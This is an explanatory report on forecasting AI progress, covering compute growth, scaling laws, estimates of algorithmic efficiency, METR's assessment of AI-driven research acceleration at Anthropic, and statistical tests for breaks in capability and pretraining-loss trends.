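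The compute used in a single training run could grow faster than its developer's total computing capacity for a while, if the run took a rising share of that capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used all of them for one run for nine months, at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. This is 30 times as many as Grok 4 used, or about two years of growth at 5 times a year. But OpenAI would have no capacity left during those months to serve customers or run experiments.

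Developers have reasons to keep experimenting before they attempt a much larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Anthropic researcher's view that a company should make sure its algorithms are right before paying for a very large run. It adds that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals. As with aircraft after 1976, the largest runs could grow more slowly because few developers want larger ones.

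### What scaling laws predict

A slowdown in compute matters for capability forecasts because of *scaling laws*, equations that relate a model's pretraining loss to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. OpenAI researchers published such equations in 2020, and Lohn and Musser used them to estimate the minimum compute for models much larger than GPT-3. If a developer balances model size and data well, the loss $L$ follows a power law in compute $C$:

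$$L = E + aC^{-b}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Developers estimate $E$, $a$ and $b$ from smaller runs, then forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it. If $b$ were 0.05, to take an invented value, ten times as much compute would remove 11% of the reducible loss, $L - E$. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

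Steady progress in reducing loss therefore depends on exponential growth in compute. If compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls by $b \ln G$ a year. If spending and run length stop growing, so that $G$ drops from 5 to 1.49, the yearly improvement falls from $1.61b$ to $0.40b$, about a quarter as much, whatever the value of $b$.

Better algorithms would soften this slowdown. If they multiply effective compute by 3 a year, combined growth drops from 15-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and improvement continues at 55% of its former rate. This assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't slow down when researchers have less compute for experiments. Compute growth can't explain the sevenfold faster fall in loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured in 2026, because under a scaling law, compute would have to grow about 78,000-fold (5⁷) a year.

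### Reinforcement learning and inference

Scaling laws for pretraining leave out what happens afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, which had about the same pretraining loss but have capability scores of 149 and 127. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference.

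Such a gain can come quickly at first because the new stage starts with little compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute. If its compute grows 20-fold a year while total training compute grows 5-fold, its share rises to 4%, 16% and then 64%. The share can't quadruple again, so after about three years growth in reinforcement learning compute has to slow to about 5-fold a year, even if the method still works as well as before. The capability already gained remains, but a forecaster who extrapolates from the fast years will overestimate later gains.

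Similarly, training compute for language models grew faster than for AI models in general until about mid-2020, when the largest language models caught up with the overall frontier. Growth then slowed to about 5 times a year. The same pattern would explain OpenAI's 2012–2018 trend, if Epoch AI is right that early researchers were drawing on unused computing power.

It is harder to tell when reinforcement learning will finish catching up, because companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute. Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. That is a fifth of Grok 4's total, so Anthropic could still expand reinforcement learning considerably on models of that size. Companies would have more reason to expand it if pretraining slowed.

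Capacity for *inference*, the running of trained models, has also grown quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 reflects hardware better suited to this work. Developers can also improve results by letting a model reason for longer, but ten times as much reasoning makes an answer roughly ten times as expensive. Growth in the amount of reasoning has to slow once an answer costs as much as it is worth to the user.

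Inference also uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024, and the rest for inference. If a company's total compute quadruples while the share for research and training falls from two-thirds to a half, the compute for research and training only triples.

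## How long gains in algorithmic efficiency can last

Better algorithms could keep AI improving after growth in compute slows, but only if the algorithms keep improving quickly. Nobody knows their current pace well. Published estimates of how quickly they reduce the compute needed for a given result range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To track it, researchers choose a test score or other performance level and find the least compute that reached it at different dates. If a score took 10²⁴ operations at first and 10²³ three years later, efficiency grew tenfold. That is a drift of 0.77 a year (ln 10 / 3), or a doubling every 11 months.

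### From image recognition to language

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months.

The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Suppose an old method can never classify more than 80% of images correctly, while a new one can reach 90%. At a target of 75%, the new method might need half as much compute as the old one. At 85%, the old method would fail with any amount of compute, so the measured gain would be infinite. Epoch AI makes the same criticism, that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy and seem to explain almost all progress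 when it is hard.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate statistically. (Ho later led the work on the *Rosetta Stone* capability index.) They collected the losses of 231 models on standard texts and fitted a scaling law in which a later model behaves as if it were larger and had more data:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{aY})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bY})^{\beta}}.$$

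Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), $D$ is the amount of training data, and $Y$ is the number of years since a starting date. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so compute efficiency grows at the rate $a + b$. If the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the compute would halve every 8 months.

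"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This implies that efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. Over five years, the central rate compounds to a 141-fold gain, the low rate to 18-fold and the high rate to about 10,000-fold. Pooling the paper's ten best statistical models widens the interval for the halving time to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

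The interval is wide because developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a trend break by estimating separate rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. This is only mild evidence against a slowdown up to 2023, because the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

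### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual innovations behind this trend. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements partly overlapped and together gave only 7.9-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold implied by the trend in Ho and colleagues' paper.

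Much of the gap closes if some innovations save more compute at larger scales. The most important of these innovations was the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with up to 29 million parameters to 2023 training budgets.

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
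| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total, which works out to 2.1-fold a year. Because the extrapolation is long, a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain.

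A new method's efficiency advantage can grow with scale, even without further innovation. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.08}$ with an old method and as $C^{-0.10}$ with a new one. Ten times as much compute cuts the new method's reducible loss by 21%. The old method would need 17.8 times as much compute (10 to the power 0.10/0.08) for the same cut. The new method's advantage therefore grows 1.78-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises by about 50% a year. If compute growth slows to 1.49-fold a year, efficiency rises by only 10% a year.

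The rate therefore also depends on the method chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to a simpler transformer. A forecaster who adds that 63% to a compute forecast based on the transformer's own scaling law counts the same improvement twice.

Other evidence points to compute as the main source of progress at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released from 2022 to 2025 and found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance differences among the best models. Better techniques mattered more for models further from the frontier.

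### Catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated it from the benchmark scores of models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, the post fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute. The estimated compute requirement fell 16-fold per year at the median level, and about 60-fold per year when averaged across levels on a logarithmic scale.

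Results for individual levels ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, so the method is unstable. One critic suspected that a few inefficient early models, such as Grok 3, had made their successors look efficient. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The post's author settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic also expected rapid catch-up on this measure and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over one year for one benchmark level.

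| Study | What it measured | Fall in compute needed, per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| MIRI | Catch-up on benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

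The last row includes improvements that the others leave out. Later models have had more training in reasoning, which raises scores but often makes each answer more expensive. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Some small models are trained on the outputs of larger ones, which is called *distillation*. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations learns from one trained with 10²⁶, counting only the smaller figure overstates the method's efficiency by up to a factor of 100.

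Most estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data explains a large fraction of that progress, though it bases this on experience rather than detailed evidence. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. The distinction matters for extrapolation because a shortage of good new data could end one source of progress while researchers were still finding better algorithms.

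Several estimates cluster near 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One is Ho and colleagues' figure, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from a study of open models that adjusted for falling hardware prices. Amodei had probably seen earlier estimates, so his guess adds little independent evidence.

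The right rate to use depends on the question. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today. Matching it in two years would take about 10²⁵ operations if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and 4 × 10²³ if it grows 16-fold. The faster rate may suit a forecast of when smaller developers will match today's best models. It is a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve, because the leading developers have nobody ahead of them to copy.

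### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public contest, running since May 2024, to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest is unusually well documented. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* explains that the organisers keep the design, time and training curve of every record-setting model. A forecaster can therefore test for trend breaks without guessing how much compute anyone used.

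In an informal analysis, a forum user used a standard test for a break in the trend when its location isn't known in advance. The test finds the break that most improves the fit, and it requires stronger evidence because it searches every possible break. The clearest break came at record 12, when contestants adopted a faster way of computing attention, the step in which a transformer relates words to one another.

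Training time fell roughly as $n^{-0.80}$ before the break and as $n^{-0.53}$ after it, where $n$ is the number of records set so far. Doubling the number of records cut the time by 43% in the first phase and by 31% in the second. This fits the idea that contestants found the biggest savings first. But the slowdown is per record, and records arrived very unevenly, so progress per year may not have slowed. Contestants may also have started to submit smaller improvements.

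The speedrun fixes model size and the dataset, so it leaves out gains that appear only at large scale and gains from better data. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those gains account for most of the progress. The speedrun also measures time, and some software changes save time without reducing the number of operations.

### Why progress could slow

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research than the last. To keep doubling efficiency every 8.4 months, the field must increase its research effort by 78% a year. If effort stops growing, the next doublings take 12.6, 18.9 and 28 months.

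Computer science has a longer record. Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traced families of algorithms for common problems. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical optimum. Nobody has shown that language models are near such a limit.

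A slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic research, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Innovations that help mainly at large scale may look unpromising in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so researchers with limited compute could miss them. Long periods of small refinements may separate major changes like the transformer, in which case a steady average rate of gains over 11 years would be weak evidence about the next three.

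### Why progress could speed up

AI itself now does part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that such an increase still means each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

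Performance on one research task has risen much faster. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. But performance on one well-defined task can improve enormously while research as a whole is still limited by the time experiments take.

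More research output may raise the growth rate only temporarily. In the example where each doubling takes 50% more research, suppose AI triples research output once and then provides no further increase. Efficiency grows three times as fast at first, but the extra progress makes further ideas harder to find, so growth eventually returns to its old rate. By then, efficiency is 2.7 doublings (ln 3 / ln 1.5), or 23 months, ahead of where it would have been.

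To keep growth twice as fast, AI's contribution must keep increasing, by 78% a year in this example. If each doubling of efficiency makes AI useful enough to raise research output by more than 50%, the next doubling takes less time, and progress accelerates. If the increase is below 50%, extra human researchers and compute have to make up the difference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that scale-dependent gains could support an argument either for or against runaway progress.

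### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, and compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

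| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. One rival explanation, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, is that Anthropic got its boost from reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did.

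If compute growth didn't change, algorithms and data must have sped up by more than capability did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the implications. Let $s$ be the overall speed-up and $a$ the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms. The speed-up in algorithms is then

$$1 + \frac{s-1}{a}.$$

If algorithms supplied half of earlier growth, doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve three times as fast. Research needs both labour and compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that output is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling output without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. The next table applies this reasoning to two overall speed-ups. The 38% share for algorithms comes from combining Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency with 5-fold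 yearly growth in compute.

| Overall speed-up | Labour needed if algorithms supplied 50% | Labour needed if algorithms supplied 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 13 times |

After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the table shows how much it depends on two poorly measured inputs. Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require the feedback to stay strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and one year of faster progress can't establish that it will.

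Most of the evidence that could settle how long these gains will last is secret. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR reported no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

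Readers therefore have to treat the conclusion as expert testimony. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding is more credible because it went against these expectations, but it covers only one company, and METR is unsure how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to other work.

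### How much of the trend a forecaster can use

The direction of the trend is much better established than its rate. In every estimate in the earlier table, efficiency for the best-funded developers grows faster than chip performance per dollar, which improves 1.49-fold a year. Even this is doubtful for small models, for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade, less than the gain in hardware.

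Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters less if a forecaster extrapolates the capability trend directly. That trend already includes the effects of both compute and algorithms, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much each contributed, as long as both keep growing as before. How much each contributed becomes important when the growth of one is about to change. The next table extends the earlier calculation in which growth in training compute drops from 5-fold to 1.49-fold a year.

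| Assumption about algorithmic efficiency | Pace of progress that remains |
|---|---|
| Grows 6.4-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 65% |
| Grows 2.7-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 53% |
| Grows 1.8-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 45% |
| Slows in proportion to compute growth | 25% |

The first three rows use the centre and ends of Ho and colleagues' interval, but they differ less than might be expected. Whether algorithmic progress depends on growing compute matters more than its exact past rate. None of the rows includes further acceleration from AI speeding up research, which could outweigh the loss of compute growth. As a central case, a forecaster can reasonably extend a rate of 2-fold to 3-fold a year for two or three years, as long as compute keeps growing. Beyond that, separate forecasts for slower compute growth and for strong AI feedback would show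 the main uncertainty, which a single fitted rate hides.

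## Telling a real break in AI capability trends from noise

Forecasters have claimed three changes in the pace of AI since 2024: faster progress after reasoning models arrived, a slowdown in METR's time horizons from mid-2025, and a much steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026. Each claim rests on at most a few dozen models, and sometimes on only 13. With so little data, some bent line will nearly always fit better than a straight one, so forecasters need a stricter test than a better fit.

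### Testing for a break

The simplest bent curve is a *hinge*, two straight lines that meet at a break date. It has four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date), while a straight line has two. The extra parameters can only improve the fit to past data, even if nothing has changed. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for them:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n.$$

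Here $n$ is the number of data points, $k$ is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the curve. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. With 12 models, the hinge's two extra parameters add 2 × ln 12 = 4.97 to its BIC, so it has the lower BIC only if it cuts the RSS by more than 34%.

That penalty is often too small. Each break date a forecaster tries adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. BIC in this form also assumes that one model's distance from the curve is unrelated to the next one's. A random walk with constant drift can stay on one side of its trend line for years, so a hinge can fit the data better than a straight line even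 though the drift never changed.

Hindcasting is harder to pass by luck. The forecaster fits each rival curve to the early data, scores its forecasts of the later data, then adds the next data point to the early set and repeats (an *expanding window*). A curve whose extra parameters fit noise will usually forecast badly, so the method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

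Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and its WeirdML V2 index. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and ranked them by their errors in predicting the six months of data after each cutoff. It then checked whether dropping some of the data changed which curve ranked first.

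| Measure | First cutoff | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No |

For the three measures that sped up, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Using data up to mid-2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

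The jump also helps to explain why Epoch AI, when it looked for a single change of pace in ECI, found a 90% speed-up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A hinge can't represent a jump, so it has to bend early to reach the new level. In September 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 4 points higher than the best non-reasoning model at the time. If growth was 6 points a year before the jump and 14 after it, the two trend lines cross 4 / (14 − 6) = 0.5 years before the jump, in March 2024. A forecaster who trusted the hinge's date could waste a lot of time looking for something that changed that spring.

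The same analysis found a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. The two estimates differ in size and date, although they cover many of the same models.

Epoch AI's study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't establish the new rate. Several curves that keep accelerating forecast almost as well as the pair of lines, and they imply very different futures. The idea of separating reasoning models from the rest also came in hindsight, so a forecaster in early 2024 would not have had that curve among the candidates. The three positive results overlap, since ECI and the mathematics index draw on some of the same benchmarks.

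The negative result is even weaker. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. Its straight-line trend is consistent with either no speed-up or a moderate one.

### METR's doubling time

METR originally estimated a doubling every 212 days, or 7 months, from 2019 to 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had data from only about six models. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, models released in 2024 and 2025 showed a doubling time of about 4 months. By early 2026, Cotra estimated it at roughly 3.5 months, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

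That article highlights the increase from 5-hour tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12-hour tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. Those two results alone imply a doubling every 1.8 months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, which would mean almost no increase, so the two results aren't enough to establish a rate. METR also corrected its measurements in March 2026 because of a mistake in its statistical method.

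A longer comparison is more convincing. Suppose a forecaster had started from Opus 4.5's 5 hours in November 2025 and projected one year ahead.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours |
| 3.5 months | 54 hours |

In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for GPT-6 Astra. That is 2.5 times what the 7-month doubling trend predicted. METR had replaced its tasks since the start of the trend, so the comparison spans two different tests, but the tests would have to differ greatly for the 7-month pace to still be right.

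The uneven difficulty of the time-horizon scale may have distorted growth estimates that include earlier models, but it can't explain the recent fast growth. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so horizons should have grown unusually fast while models passed through that range, then slowed. The best models had passed 30 minutes well before GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, yet horizons kept growing faster than the 7-month trend.

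METR's tasks are still skewed towards work that a computer can check, so a break in its time-horizon trend is evidence of a break in AI capability at well-specified technical work, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

### A slowdown that did not happen

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025. The inflection point, after which each month adds fewer minutes than the one before, was 6 June 2025. On this fit, growth had been slowing for eight months when they published.

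A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve must already have been above half its ceiling. Since the curve typically missed the measured horizons by only about 5 minutes, its ceiling can't have been much above 4.6 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the preprint. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of that estimate was above the ceiling fitted in the preprint. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the preprint first among plateaus that forecasters declared too early.

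Ge and colleagues did not present the curve as a forecast. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their fit is still a useful example because it matched past data so well and then failed. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Even a test that penalises the sigmoid for its extra parameter would have strongly favoured it. With 15 models, its BIC is 58 and the exponential's is 93 (lower is better).

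The comparison was uneven because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. A 10% miss on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the squared error, but a 10% miss on a 5-minute horizon adds only 0.25. The few newest models therefore determined almost all of the sigmoid's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two errors were not directly comparable.

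There is a deeper problem with estimating any ceiling from early data. METR points out that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can give wildly different ceilings. Rearranging the S-curve rule from earlier gives the ceiling $C$ in terms of the current level $y$, the current growth rate $g$ and the early growth rate $r$:

$$C = \frac{y}{1 - g/r}.$$

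Suppose the level is 100 and the early growth rate was 0.70 a year.

| Measured current growth rate | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 500 |
| 0.63 | 1,000 |
| 0.665 | 2,000 |
| 0.70 | none |

With a volatility of 0.16, four years of data leave a standard error of 0.08 in the growth rate. That is larger than the difference in growth rate between a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with no ceiling. The estimate becomes useful only after growth has slowed a lot, when the forecaster hardly needs the curve.

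Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which a horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They dated the first inflection to November 2024 and the second to June 2026. The model's forecast followed METR's 7-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. That trend was too slow, so the forecast was too low well before it flattened. Starting from GPT-5, the trend gives a horizon of only about 4 hours in February 2026.

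They also proved a result that is more reliable than the fits. If several technologies multiply together and each follows a sigmoid, growth on a logarithmic scale slows as each one passes its inflection point. With five technologies that each add 0.2 a year at first, growth starts at 1.0 a year, drops to about 0.8 after the first inflection, then to 0.6, and finally to zero. New technologies have to keep arriving to prevent this slowdown, and we can't tell from the theorem or from METR's data when they will stop.

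### The 2026 fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest apparent break is in pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly drop in loss increases from 0.022 to 0.156.

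The choice of slope makes a big practical difference. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to set shared limits on development. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. Models would cross that window in seven weeks at the new slope, compared with eleven months at the old one.

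The headline ratio of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, depending on how one fits the trend. The range is wide because the old slope is close to zero, so small changes in it greatly change the ratio. An old slope of 0.039 instead of 0.022 would make the ratio 4, and a slope of 0.016 would make it about 10. The difference between the old and new slopes varies much less, from roughly 0.12 to 0.14 a year.

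Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a possible flaw in the early data. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise from, say, 0.80 to 0.84 with no change in the model's ability. That would hide almost two years of progress at the old slope, making the early line too flat and exaggerating the break. However, a change made in 2024 can't have caused the steep fall in 2026.

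Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Using the same sample for every model removes some of the error, because a passage that is unusually hard to predict raises every model's loss. But it would not help if newer models had trained on code very similar to the sample, which would lower their losses with no general gain.

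Even if the break is real, it could be a backlog of research arriving all at once, as gw argues. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, right next to the bend, as two years of research producing results together. gw calls the backlog explanation the null hypothesis, meaning the default unless evidence favors another.

The backlog explanation implies a specific rate of progress. Over two years at the old slope and six months at the new one, the loss falls by 0.122. If this progress was steady and merely reached the models late, the underlying rate was 0.122 / 2.5 = 0.049 a year, about twice the old slope and a third of the new one. A forecaster who accepts gw's account should therefore expect the loss to keep falling faster than it did before 2026, but much more slowly than it has since.

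On 4 December 2026, Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which allows a comparison with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The change may be clearer at OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI had fallen behind and was catching up. But OpenAI catching up can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so both companies may share a smaller speed-up.

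Comparing the two companies' losses directly can't settle this, because the companies used different test data and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage. If one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Tokenization affects slopes in the same way, so comparing how fast the companies' losses are falling also requires a common unit, such as loss per character.

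### Why ECI shows no matching break

Growth in benchmark scores did not speed up over this period. By Epoch AI's scores, the ECI frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If base models had suddenly begun improving several times as fast, this growth might be expected to speed up as well.

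The period is too short to tell from OpenAI's own models whether progress sped up or slowed down. Their scores rose at 18 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but at 10 points a year if the period ends with GPT-5.6 Sol in July instead. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is enough to produce an apparent speed-up or slowdown.

METR offered an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. ECI and METR's own capability index let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure both kinds of progress, whereas loss measures only progress in predicting text.

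OpenAI's history supports the first part of this. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, ECI rose from 126 to 153.

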